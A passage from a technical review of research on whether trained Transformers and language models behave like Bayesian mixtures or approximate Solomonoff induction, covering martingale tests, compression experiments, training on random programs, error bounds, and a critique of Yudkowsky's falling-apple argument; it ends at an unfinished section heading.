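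The Transformer they trained on it represents each token by 64 numbers, which each layer modifies in turn. They used linear regression to look for a flat two-dimensional slice of this 64-dimensional space that matched the belief states, and found the same fractal. The regression probably didn't produce this shape just because it had 64 dimensions to choose from. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it held up when they fitted the slice on 20% of the data and checked it on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

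A second machine writes two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the two was 1. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The network was trained only to predict the next symbol, but it still represented these states differently. The distances between its internal representations matched the distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), and matched the distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of 0.31. This information was spread over several layers, and some of it was missing from the last layer, where only the next symbol matters.

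These are the most direct signs of a posterior inside a network that anyone has described in such detail. They show that the information is present and easy to read out, but regression alone can't show how the network computes or uses it. Each network had also learned only one small machine, so its posterior was over where that machine was in its cycle, not over which of many possible machines had produced the data.

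Researchers have proposed ways a Transformer might do the calculation. Attention averages information from earlier tokens using positive weights that add up to one, as posterior probabilities do. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, works out the assumptions under which this average is a posterior mean, and points out that a posterior mean alone doesn't guarantee good prediction. For example, the mean is one half for both the fair coin and the coin with two identical sides, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

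### Which prior does a network learn?

Suppose a network trains only on the two coins above and is then tested on a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. After twenty heads in a row, the Bayesian mixture for its training data still predicts heads with a probability of about 0.75, because it includes only those two coins. Laplace's rule, which allows for every possible bias, gives a probability of about 0.95.

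*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies which of these two strategies Transformers adopt. In one experiment, a Transformer predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn. The researchers generate a fixed set of urns at random and train the model only on those. A "memorizing" predictor is the Bayesian mixture over the urns in the training set, while a "generalizing" predictor is the Bayesian mixture over all the urns that could have been in it. The researchers ran similar experiments with linear regression and classification.

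The derivation above shows that memorizing is better on the training data, where the training urns are the only ones that occur, so a perfectly trained network would memorize. Yet the Transformers trained on many different urns behaved like the generalizing predictor. Those trained on a moderate number often generalized at first and memorized only after much more training, when they also got worse at new urns. Aswadi and colleagues found the same two effects when they examined the posteriors of such networks instead of their predictions.

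Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity, much like the one in singular learning theory. A list of a thousand urns is more complicated than a rule that counts colours, so a network biased towards simplicity starts with the rule. Memorizing the urns gives a slightly lower loss, and over a long training run that advantage adds up until it outweighs the extra complexity. With more urns there is more to memorize, so the switch comes later. They turned this into a formula that treats training as Bayesian updating between the two strategies. After they fitted three free parameters, the formula predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly, including under conditions they hadn't used for the fit.

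The fit is impressive, but the experiments compared only two strategies, which the researchers had picked in advance, in settings simple enough that both could be written down. The experiments also complicate the Bayesian account of language models, because even if a model resembles a Bayesian mixture, its prior needn't match the one in its training data. The model's own bias towards simplicity changes the prior. The generalizing networks were also useful on new urns because training had fallen short of the optimum.

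### The martingale test

Researchers can check whether a large language model's predictions are consistent with some Bayesian mixture, even when they don't know the prior they would need to compare the model with the correct one. One check uses the fact that a Bayesian's predictions don't change, on average, when it updates on data sampled from those predictions.

With the two coins, the probability of heads after one head is 5/8. Suppose the predictor invents the next toss by sampling from its own prediction. With probability 5/8 it invents a head, and its forecast for the toss after that rises to 0.7. With probability 3/8 it invents a tail, and the forecast falls to 0.5. The average forecast is 5/8 × 0.7 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 5/8, the same as the original forecast. A quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value is called a martingale. The property holds for every Bayesian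 mixture over hypotheses in which the order of the data carries no information, however many steps the predictor invents.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied this test to language models. They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest, so that the company can decide whether to stop early. If the model's forecasts drift as it fills in patients, the answer depends on which patient it fills in first, even though the order is arbitrary.

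The first experiment gave the models 50 tosses of a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time and had them continue the sequence. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 further tosses, more models fell outside that range. When the data were numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 failed clearly, even over a short continuation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease.

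Falck and colleagues also checked how fast the models' uncertainty shrank as the number of tosses in the prompt grew. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few tosses. The large version of GPT-3 and a model from the company Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

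That conclusion seems right as a claim about exact Bayesian inference on these tasks. As Falck and colleagues recognize, failures over long continuations matter less than failures over short ones. A model that is nearly Bayesian at every step, but has a 1% chance of going off course at each one, will go off course in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. The models they tested also all date from 2023 or earlier.

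The test also checks two things at once. A predictor passes only if it is Bayesian and assumes that order doesn't matter. An exact Bayesian who knew it was reading the output of the machine that writes 0, 1 and a random bit would expect different things at different positions, so it would fail the test. A language model has been trained on many sequences of numbers that contain trends and cycles, and a Bayesian that had seen the same data might reasonably give some weight to such patterns. This could excuse some drift, though less easily in the experiment with patients, where the order plainly has no meaning.

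### How far from Bayesian?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exactly Bayesian and ask how much the deviations cost. Suppose the Bayesian probability of some outcome is 0.7, and a model gives it 0.8 when the examples come in one order and 0.6 when they come in another. The average over the two orders is exactly right, but any single prompt has only one order. The model's expected extra loss is then about 0.036 bits per prediction. In general, if b is the Bayesian prediction, q^g the model's prediction for the order g and q̄ its average over all orders, then

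$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,q^{g})\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,\bar q) + J$$

The term J is the number of extra bits that come from using one order instead of the average, and it is never negative. In the example, the first term on the right is zero, so J accounts for all 0.036 bits.

Chlon and colleagues measured the total gap between a Bayesian predictor and two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which have 7 and 14 billion weights. After 256 coin tosses, the models' losses on the next toss were 0.020 and 0.011 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's. With four possible outcomes instead of two, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These figures are for predictions mixed with a small uniform component, which rules out enormous losses. On a harder task, predicting the next digit in a noisy linear relationship, the smaller model's gap fell from 0.39 bits after 25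 examples to 0.13 bits after 100. The researchers concluded that the signal marking each token's position in the text makes the models sensitive to the order of the examples.

By a standard estimate, after 256 tosses, not knowing the coin's exact bias adds only about 0.003 bits to a Bayesian's prediction error on the next toss. The smaller model's deviation from Bayes' rule adds 0.020 bits, several times as much. Whether the model counts as "approximately Bayesian" depends on the use. The deviation would hardly matter for guessing the next toss, but it could matter a great deal in the drug trial, where small errors accumulate over 50 invented patients.

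Chlon and colleagues also report that the models' predictions are closer to the Bayesian ones than to a non-Bayesian alternative, the raw frequencies in the prompt, mostly when there are few examples. This comparison is less decisive than it might be because raw frequencies give zero probability to anything that hasn't happened yet, so almost any sensible predictor would do better.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, divide the error differently. They show that the expected squared error is the sum of a "Bayes gap", the distance between the model and the ideal Bayesian predictor, and a "posterior variance", the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor has. In the two-coin example, the ideal estimate of the coin's bias after one head is 0.625, and its expected squared error is 0.047. A model that estimates 0.7 adds a gap of 0.075², or about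 0.006, for a total of about 0.053. More training can shrink only the gap, whereas a longer prompt reduces the variance.

The gap provably shrinks as the number and length of the training prompts grow, provided the network is large enough. When training mixes several types of task, uncertainty about which type a prompt belongs to vanishes exponentially with the number of examples. If the inputs in a prompt differ from those in training, only the gap grows, by an amount proportional to the difference. This makes the worry about unusual prompts precise.

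The paper's theorems are narrower than its title suggests. They apply to a simplified Transformer that gives every example equal attention, so the order of the examples can't affect its predictions. Researchers have found that order does affect the predictions of real language models. The proofs also assume that training finds the weights with the lowest error on the training data.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to make real models more consistent. They asked the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers left in the prompt. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers started with five independently sampled answers in the prompt. They also fine-tuned models with an extra loss that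 penalizes drift, which reduces the need for the repeated answers.

Kim and colleagues note that steady averages are necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. The property is itself a weak requirement, because a model that picks its first answer at random and repeats it forever passes the test perfectly, even if the answer is bad.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

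A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. A Bayesian mixture is calibrated on data drawn from its own prior, so pretraining on log loss should push a language model towards calibration. But calibration is a lower standard than being Bayesian. In the game with two coins, a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 1/2 is calibrated, but it ignores the evidence from earlier tosses.

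Post-training changes which probabilities score best. Suppose a pretrained model gives answer A a calibrated probability of 0.7 and answer B a calibrated probability of 0.3. If reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, sampling from those probabilities averages 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while always answering A averages 0.7. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1. Log loss would push it back, because increasing that probability to 0.99 raises the average loss from 0.88 to 2.0 bits, but this kind of reward doesn't include log loss.

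Something like this happened with GPT-4. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pretrained model's confidence in its answers generally matched how often they were right, and that post-training made the match worse. Falck and colleagues suggest that training on instructions may also explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the older GPT-3 on the coin tosses. They didn't test a model before and after such training, so the difference could have other causes. The Alibaba models that came within a few hundredths of a bit of the Bayesian predictor had also been trained on instructions, which suggests that such training doesn't always do much harm to predictions this simple.

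The damage may also be partly reversible. Kim and colleagues report that once repeated answering or their fine-tuning method has stabilized a model's answers, its probabilities are better calibrated and its accuracy is no lower. The fine-tuning rewards consistency between the model's own predictions and doesn't require the true probabilities of the correct answers, which nobody knows for most questions.

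## How close do trained networks come to Solomonoff induction?

A language model can predict coin tosses almost as well as a Bayesian predictor and still be far from Solomonoff induction. The Bayesian predictors in the coin experiments averaged over a few coins or over every possible bias, whereas Solomonoff's predictor averages over every program. Nobody can directly measure how far a network is from Solomonoff's predictor, because that predictor can't be computed. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as how well networks compress data and how they compare with Bayesian mixtures small enough to compute.

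### Language models as compressors

A predictor with low log loss can compress data well through arithmetic coding, and a receiver running the same predictor can decode the result. Used this way, Solomonoff's M would compress any data to within a constant number of bits of what any computable predictor achieves. If a network compresses kinds of data it never saw in training, that is at least a hint of similar generality.

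Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) review the evidence, much of it from their own earlier work, in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. In one experiment, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only on text, to compress pictures and recorded speech. It shrank the pictures to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for the image format PNG, and the speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. The weights stayed fixed, so the model probably picked up the regularities of pictures and sound from the data it had already compressed.

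These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and the experiment compressed one gigabyte of data. The model saves 0.093 gigabytes per gigabyte of speech compared with FLAC, so anyone who had to send the model along with the recordings would need about 1,500 gigabytes of speech before the total was smaller than with FLAC. That is a harsh comparison, since one model can compress many kinds of file. But size also matters in Solomonoff's theory, which gives a predictor less weight in the mixture the longer the program that computes it.

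Smaller networks can beat the standard compressors even when the network's own size is counted as part of the compressed data. Genewein and colleagues report that David Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues did this on a gigabyte of data with networks of up to 20 million weights. However, these networks did well only on the kinds of data they had trained on. No network in the two studies both beat the standard compressors with its size counted and did well on new kinds of data.

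Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, object that compression is a weak test. Ordinary compressors look for repeated strings and uneven frequencies, and they don't search for programs. For example, a short program can print the binary digits of π, so Solomonoff's predictor would soon predict them almost perfectly, but an ordinary compressor can't distinguish them from coin tosses.

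A small experiment by Zenil and colleagues supports the objection. They showed several predictors the first 16 bits of sequences that came from simple rules, then scored their guesses for the next 64 bits. Context-tree weighting had a much lower log loss than a small Transformer trained on the same 16 bits (0.81 against 6.89), but both guessed only about 54% of the bits correctly. Averaging over all the rules that fitted the 16 bits raised accuracy to 75% when every rule counted equally. Giving shorter rules more weight lowered it to 65%, so the preference for short rules didn't help in this experiment.

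### Training on random programs

A more direct way to bring a network close to the ideal is to change its training data. Since a perfectly trained network would match the Bayesian mixture over the sources of its data, a network trained on the outputs of random programs should approach Solomonoff's predictor. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024).

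Calculating M(x) requires finding every program that prints x. Sampling from M is far easier, because it only requires feeding coin tosses to a universal computer and recording what it prints. Some programs never finish, so the researchers stopped each one after a fixed number of steps. They proved that the distribution of the samples approaches M as the limits on program length, running time and output length grow.

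The researchers wrote a simple programming language with seven instructions, which move along a row of memory cells, change the value in a cell, jump to another part of the program or print a symbol. They ran random programs in this language for 1,000 steps each, with 200 memory cells and a limit of 256 printed symbols. They trained five kinds of network, including Transformers and LSTMs, in three sizes. Each network trained for 500,000 steps with 128 sequences per step, or 64 million sequences in total.

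Most random programs print something dull, so the researchers chose instructions from a distribution that favours promising combinations, which produced interesting programs 137 times as often. They proved that this still gives a universal prior, though for a different universal computer. The freedom to choose that computer led Sterkenburg to doubt that simplicity explains the theory's success. With unlimited data the choice of distribution would matter little, but a network with limited training learns mostly about the programs that its developers made common.

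Larger networks predicted the outputs better, and all the networks beat a benchmark based on Solomonoff's theory. Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated the benchmark by removing redundant instructions from the program that generated each sequence and taking the prior probability of the shortened program. This gives an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss, but they call the limit rather loose. For example, if the shortened program has a prior probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, the limit is 40 bits, but the ideal predictor might lose only 25 bits if many other programs print the same sequence. A network that lost 35 bits would then beat the benchmark and still lose 10 bits more than the ideal predictor. The result shows that networks can learn a good deal about the outputs of programs, but we can't tell from it how far they remain from the ideal predictor.

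The researchers could make an exact comparison on an easier kind of data, for which context-tree weighting is the correct Bayesian predictor. The largest Transformers and LSTMs matched it on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed, while the LSTMs did better. Genewein and colleagues think the likely cause is the signal that marks each symbol's position, which takes values beyond position 256 that were absent from training. The failure matters because Solomonoff's error bound covers infinitely long sequences, and these Transformers failed at four times their training length.

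Grau-Moya and colleagues also used 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, to test the networks they had trained on program outputs. The Transformers' accuracy on these tasks improved slightly, which suggests they had learned some reusable patterns. The researchers propose mixing program outputs into ordinary training sets. They say they can't guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction.

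Genewein and colleagues extend the argument to ordinary language models. They regard a huge collection of text, code and mathematics as a sample from a heavily biased but approximately universal distribution, and suggest that large models may be among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far. One of their examples is a Transformer that Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained on data from 10 million games to predict how the chess program Stockfish would evaluate positions. The network played strongly and solved unseen puzzles without searching through future moves, but even with 270 million weights it didn't fully match Stockfish.

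The chess network shows that training can let a network compute much of the result of a long calculation in a single pass, but it doesn't show that human text is close to a universal sample. A short program can list the sums of successive primes, but the web contains far more recipes than such lists. A model trained on the web should therefore assign a higher probability to recipes, and nobody has measured how far its distribution is from any particular universal prior.

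### Wan and Mei's proof

In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) claim to have proved that ordinary training approximates the universal prior and that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction.

Their proof starts with a trained language model and a text x. Arithmetic coding turns the text into a string of bits, which is short if the model predicts the text well. Add the number of tokens in the text and a random seed s, which determines how the model continues the text afterwards. A universal computer that contains the model can use these three items to print x and then a continuation, so together they form a program whose output begins with x. Adding up the weights of these programs for all seeds gives

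$$\overline{M}(x) = \sum_{s} 2^{-\ell(x,s)} \;\le\; M(x)$$

where ℓ(x, s) is the length of the program for the text x and the seed s. The inequality holds because M(x) includes these programs along with all the others that print x. Training lowers the log loss, which shortens the compressed text and so raises M̄(x). Wan and Mei conclude that M̄ approaches M as the loss falls.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a quantity can rise without getting close to its upper limit. Suppose again that the data are 0101 and that two programs fit them, a 6-bit program that repeats 01 and a 12-bit program that prints a 1 next. If M̄ includes only the 12-bit program, shortening that program to 10 bits quadruples M̄, from 1/4096 to 1/1024. M, which includes both programs, is still 17 times as large, and it gives a probability of 16/17 that the next bit is 0, while M̄ gives that outcome zero probability.

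Wan and Mei's own formulas count against convergence. They estimate that the compressed text takes two bits per token more than the model's log loss, so on a text of 1,000 tokens, M̄'s log loss is at least 2,000 bits higher than the model's. By the regret guarantee, M's log loss can exceed the model's by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the text is. M̄ therefore falls further behind M with every token. The two-bit estimate looks like a mistake, since arithmetic coding normally adds only a few bits to a whole text. Correcting it wouldn't fix the argument for convergence, because the proof's programs also use extra bits to record lengths, and the number of these bits grows without limit.

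The proof also treats the model's weights as part of the universal computer, so they don't count toward the length of a program. Otherwise, at 16 bits per weight, a model of Chinchilla's size would add more than a trillion bits to every program. The theory permits this choice of computer, but it makes M the universal prior of a machine built around the trained network, and each training step changes that machine. Sterkenburg's warning applies here, because any computable predictor approximates Solomonoff induction on some machine.

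Wan and Mei built M̄ from the language model, so after rescaling it predicts the next token as the language model does. The link to Solomonoff's M is an assumption, and Zenil and colleagues report that Wan and Mei describe it as one in a later version of the paper. Wan and Mei also found that language models classify texts better when the prompt contains examples the model was less confident about. This may be a useful rule for choosing examples, but many theories of learning would also predict that difficult examples help, so the result is little evidence for the proof.

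### What log loss leaves out

Zenil and colleagues argue that the training objective can't produce Solomonoff induction by itself. Log loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution of its training data, regardless of the length of the programs that could generate that data. If a complicated sequence makes up nine tenths of the data and a simple one makes up the rest, the loss is lowest when the model gives the complicated sequence a probability of 0.9. If developers remove some copies of the complicated sequence, that probability falls. More compute on the same data only brings the model closer to the data's distribution.

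This is right about log loss, and it fits the DeepMind experiment, where the preference for short programs came from the process that generated the data. It is less conclusive about trained networks, because architecture and gradient descent also favour some functions over others, and the experiments on small networks found a strong preference for simple ones. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn something like Solomonoff induction, and they tested whether existing models have done so.

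### A test of 26 open models

One study compared language models with an exactly computable mixture of 177,591 small programs that print sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some programs print one digit forever or repeat a block of up to five digits, and others calculate each digit from the previous one or two. A program's prior weight halves with every added bit of length. "Print 1 forever" is 3.58 bits long and has about 10% of the total weight, while each of the longest programs is 20.43 bits long and has less than a millionth.

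The test measures how far a predictor can fall behind a simple rival, the Krichevsky–Trofimov code. This code looks only at how often each digit has occurred. If a digit has occurred k times among the first n, the code predicts it next with probability

$$\frac{k+\tfrac12}{n+\tfrac32}$$

After the digits 0, 0, 1, for example, it gives another 0 a probability of 2.5/4.5, or 0.56. It is closely related to Laplace's rule and, like that rule, cannot learn that a sequence alternates.

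The researchers gave this code a weight of 0.10 in their reference mixture. The regret guarantee then means that the mixture's total log loss can exceed the code's by at most log₂(1/0.10) = 3.32 bits, on any sequence of any length. The largest gap in their tests was 3.316 bits. For a small network trained by log loss on outputs of the same class, the gap was 112.4 bits and still growing by 5.1 bits with each digit.

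The 26 language models have between 0.8 and 35 billion weights and come from five families, including Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. For each model, the researchers recorded the 24-digit sequence on which it fell furthest behind the code, and every model fell more than 3.32 bits behind.

| Predictor | Bits behind the code on its worst sequence of 24 digits |
|---|---|
| Reference mixture | at most 3.32 |
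| Best language model | 4.5 |
| Median language model | 36.5 |
| Worst language model | 128 |
| Always giving each digit a probability of 1/3 | at most 32.4 |

The last row is a calculation added for comparison. Blind guessing loses 38.0 bits on any 24 digits, and the code loses at least 5.6 bits, on a sequence that repeats one digit, so blind guessing can lose at most 32.4 bits more than the code. At least half the language models did worse than that on their worst sequence. They must have confidently predicted the wrong digits, because to lose 128 bits more than the code over 24 digits, a model has to give the digits that occur about one fortieth of the probability that the code gives them, on average.

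The 3.32-bit limit means little, since it follows from the weight of 0.10 that the researchers chose. With a weight of 1/200, the limit would be 7.6 bits. Even Solomonoff's own predictor could do worse than the code by as many bits as there are in the shortest program that computes the code, which on any ordinary machine would surely be more than three. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model could keep the gap within a larger constant, so whether the gap stops growing matters more than whether it stays under 3.32 bits.

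Between 96 and 256 digits, the worst gap stayed within a narrow range for three models: 6.7 to 8.3 bits for a 27-billion-weight Qwen model, 7.2 to 7.7 for a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, and 12.0 to 13.1 for a 14-billion-weight Mistral model. A Bayesian mixture that gave the code a weight between about 1/128 and 1/8,192 would behave the same way. For three other models, the gap kept growing, by roughly 20% to 50% each time the sequence doubled in length. These models don't have the guarantee of a Bayesian mixture that includes the code, although their average gap per digit was shrinking.

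Zenil and colleagues also asked whether each model's predictions could come from any mixture of the 177,591 programs, whatever the weights. They rejected this in 80 of 91 tests, and in the other 11 the measurements were too noisy to tell. But each of these programs follows a fixed rule, so the test rejects any predictor that allows for sequences none of them produces, including Solomonoff's, which allows for every program.

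The researchers also measured whether the models, like the mixture, lose less on sequences with shorter programs. Scores near 0 match the mixture and scores near 1 match the code. The results don't support a conclusion about scale in either direction, because the scores depend heavily on whether the digits are separated by spaces. In one Qwen family, the score fell from 1.42 to 0.08, towards the mixture's, as the models grew from 0.8 to 27 billion weights. In the Gemma family it rose from 0.70 to 1.63. Putting a space after each digit removed most of the trend in the Qwen family and moved one Gemma model from 2.47 to −1.74. Post-training hardly changed the scores of the two models on which the researchers tested it.

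Another weakness is how the researchers read the models' predictions. A language model also gives probability to letters, spaces and punctuation, which the researchers discarded before rescaling the digits' probabilities to sum to 1. If a model gives the three digits probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, the first becomes 0.59, although the model gave most of the probability to other characters. For one model, this step discarded 83% of the probability. The three models whose gaps settled also put the most probability outside the digits, so discarding it may have influenced the most favourable result.

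The study is a preprint, and its full protocol is in a companion paper. The researchers also recommend a rival approach that Zenil helped develop, which estimates algorithmic probability by running huge numbers of small programs. They did not test any frontier models, and they argue that systems such as GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable are no longer purely statistical language models. The measurements are good evidence that many smaller models lack a guarantee that Bayesian mixtures have, but weaker evidence about how similar those models are to Solomonoff induction on ordinary data.

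A theoretical computer scientist got more favourable results for average performance in a week-long project. He fed 10,000 sequences of zeros and ones from DeepMind's random-program generator to several versions of GPT-2, an early language model trained on text. All of them predicted the sequences much better than statistical models that used only the last few bits. They did almost as well as a Transformer he had trained on such sequences, though he had trained it for only about a tenth as long as DeepMind trained its networks. Larger versions of GPT-2 weren't consistently better. He didn't think the results settled whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that works about as well. Most of the sequences were short, so the averages are weak evidence about performance on long ones.

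### Average and worst-case error

A network can do well on average over random programs and still fail badly on particular sequences. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove how large the difference can be. They consider a predictor ρ that comes close to a Bayesian mixture ξ, in the sense that its expected log loss on data from the mixture is at most η bits higher over the whole sequence. They then compare the squared errors of the two predictors, added up over all future steps as in Solomonoff's theorem. Writing S(μ, ρ) for the total error of ρ on data from a source μ, the average over sources drawn from the prior satisfies

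$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[S(\mu,\rho) - S(\mu,\xi)\big] \le \eta \ln 2$$

If η is 0.01, the approximation adds at most 0.007 to the average error. For a single source of complexity K, under the universal prior, the guarantee is much weaker:

$$S(\mu,\rho) = O\big(K + \eta\,2^{K}\big)$$

Ignoring constants, the second term is about 10,500 when η = 0.01 and K = 20, and the ideal predictor's total error on the same source is at most about 14 by Solomonoff's theorem.

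Li and Teng show how to build a predictor that fails this badly. Suppose a source always produces the same sequence, and the mixture gives the opening of this sequence a probability of only 2⁻²⁰. Let ρ copy the mixture everywhere except after this opening, where it gives both possible bits a probability of one half for the next 10,485 steps. Each of these steps adds at most one bit to ρ's log loss relative to the mixture's. When sequences are drawn from the mixture, the opening occurs in only one case in 2²⁰, so the expected extra loss is at most 10,485/2²⁰, just under 0.01 bits. The source always produces the opening, so on the source each of the 10,485 predictions adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of about 5,240.

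They prove that for infinitely many sources, some predictor does about this badly. This is a worst case, and the proof gives no reason to think that gradient descent produces such a predictor. A network that has learned to continue one simple pattern will often continue similar ones, whereas the predictor in the proof fails on exactly one opening.

But an η of 0.01 is also optimistic. It covers the entire sequence, yet the smaller Alibaba model in Chlon and colleagues' experiment lost 0.020 bits more than the Bayesian predictor on a single coin toss. A program of 20 bits is very short, and at K = 100 the bound is so large that it guarantees nothing about any sequence a computer could ever process. Nobody knows η for a real language model, because nobody can write down the mixture behind its training data.

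The theorems also correct a formula in the review by Genewein and colleagues. The formula divides a network's expected loss on a source into the randomness of the source, the ideal predictor's regret, and the distance D_KL(M ‖ π) between the ideal predictor M and the network π. It is exact on average over sources drawn from the prior, but it can be badly wrong for a single source. The last term averages the network's errors over data from all sources, so errors on a rare source barely affect it.

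Li and Teng's results also cover cases between the average and the worst. If a group of tasks makes up a share 1/C of the training prior, the extra error on those tasks, compared with a predictor designed for them alone, is at most

$$\ln 2\,\big(\sqrt{\log_2 C} + \sqrt{C\eta}\,\big)^2$$

With η = 0.01, a group that makes up a thousandth of the training prior has a limit of about 28. If developers raise its share to a tenth and train the network equally well, the limit falls to about 3. This gives a theoretical reason for adding examples, including artificial ones, of rare but important tasks, and for reusing some old data when training a model on something new.

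The same theorem applies when someone trains a predictor with one universal computer and tests it with another. If the programs that translate between the two are c bits long, C can be as large as 4ᶜ. For a 10-bit translation, that is about a million, so a network very close to one universal prior may have almost no useful guarantee under another.

Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, then checked and revised them. The average-case result is easy to verify from the definition of a mixture, and checking the construction with the rare opening takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

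## How much can be learned from very little data?

Solomonoff's error bound implies that the ideal predictor learns a simple source from little data. The laws of physics look simple compared with the scenes they produce, so a reasoner close to the ideal might need very few observations to find them. Yudkowsky drew that conclusion in *That Alien Message*, and readers still argue about his example.

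### The falling apple

Yudkowsky imagines a Bayesian superintelligence connected to a webcam. He claims that by the third frame of a falling apple, it would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis. This would perhaps not be the dominant hypothesis, compared with Newtonian mechanics, but it would be "under direct consideration". He adds that a single frame might be enough if it also showed a bent blade of grass.

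Most of the essay is a story meant to make this plausible. Stars flicker in a pattern that encodes a grid of about 4.2 million bits, and a civilization full of Einsteins has ten years to study each grid before the next one arrives. After three grids, its physicists have a theory of the senders' universe that later grids barely change. The story illustrates Yudkowsky's claim but isn't evidence for it, because he chose the outcome.

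Solomonoff's predictor gives every computable theory some weight before any data arrive, so in that sense general relativity is under consideration before the first frame, but a theory under consideration can still be very improbable. How much the falling apple supports general relativity depends on the rival theories. One rival is that things near the ground accelerate downwards at a constant rate. If general relativity takes 100 more bits to specify, it starts with odds of about 1 to 10³⁰ against this rival. When both theories predict the same pixels, Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged, so they are still about 1 to 10³⁰ after the third frame.

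### What the frames contain

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argued in 2023 that the claim is wrong or at least misleading. titotal takes it to mean that three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the reasoner's list, and that a frame of an apple with a frame of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. Yudkowsky's own statement about relativity was weaker. titotal defends this reading by arguing that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, and that what matters is whether the reasoner can use them.

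An uncompressed colour frame of 640 × 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, takes up 7.4 million bits, so three frames take up about 22 million. Yudkowsky notes that each additional bit can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining probability. By that limit, 22 million bits are far more than a reasoner needs to pick out general relativity, which one defender guesses would fit into 8,000 bits.

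Very few of those bits are about gravity, though. Suppose the picture covers one metre from top to bottom, the camera takes 30 frames a second, and the apple starts to fall at the first frame. It drops 2.6 pixels by the second frame and 10.5 by the third. If its height can be measured to a tenth of a pixel, there are 4,800 possible heights, so each frame gives about 12.2 bits and all three give about 37. Constant acceleration has three unknowns (starting height, starting speed and acceleration), so it fits any three heights perfectly, and it would take at least a fourth frame to contradict it.

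General relativity changes the Newtonian prediction at the Earth's surface by a fraction of order

$$\frac{GM}{rc^2}\approx 7\times10^{-10}$$

where G is Newton's constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Over a fall of 10.5 pixels, that comes to about 7 billionths of a pixel. Averaging over many videos reduces random error, but it would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ videos to get from a tenth of a pixel down to that level. Even a perfect measurement wouldn't help, because the reasoner doesn't know in advance how strong gravity is. A correction that is the same throughout the picture just looks like a very slightly different strength.

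Newton's inverse-square law has the same problem. Gravity weakens by about 3 parts in 10 million between the bottom and top of the picture, so nobody could use these frames to distinguish an inverse-square law from an inverse-cube law or from constant gravity.

Many other theories fit the frames too. titotal suggests that the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or that the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in view, with its centre millions of times farther away, so a preference for simple explanations counts heavily against it.

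A second apple would make matters worse, since the two would fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and in empty space each would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of that, through a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the 1790s, but he needed balls of about 160 kilograms and a case that kept out the wind. titotal argues that physics advanced through experiments like his, which isolate one variable at a time, and that intelligence can't replace them.

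The hypothesis that the apple is in an accelerating spaceship deserves more credit than titotal gives it. Einstein started toward general relativity from the idea that a person in a closed cabin can't distinguish gravity from acceleration, so a reasoner that took the spaceship hypothesis seriously would be on the right track. But Einstein's idea depends on objects of different mass falling at the same rate, which a reasoner can't learn from watching one apple.

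### What the defenders reply

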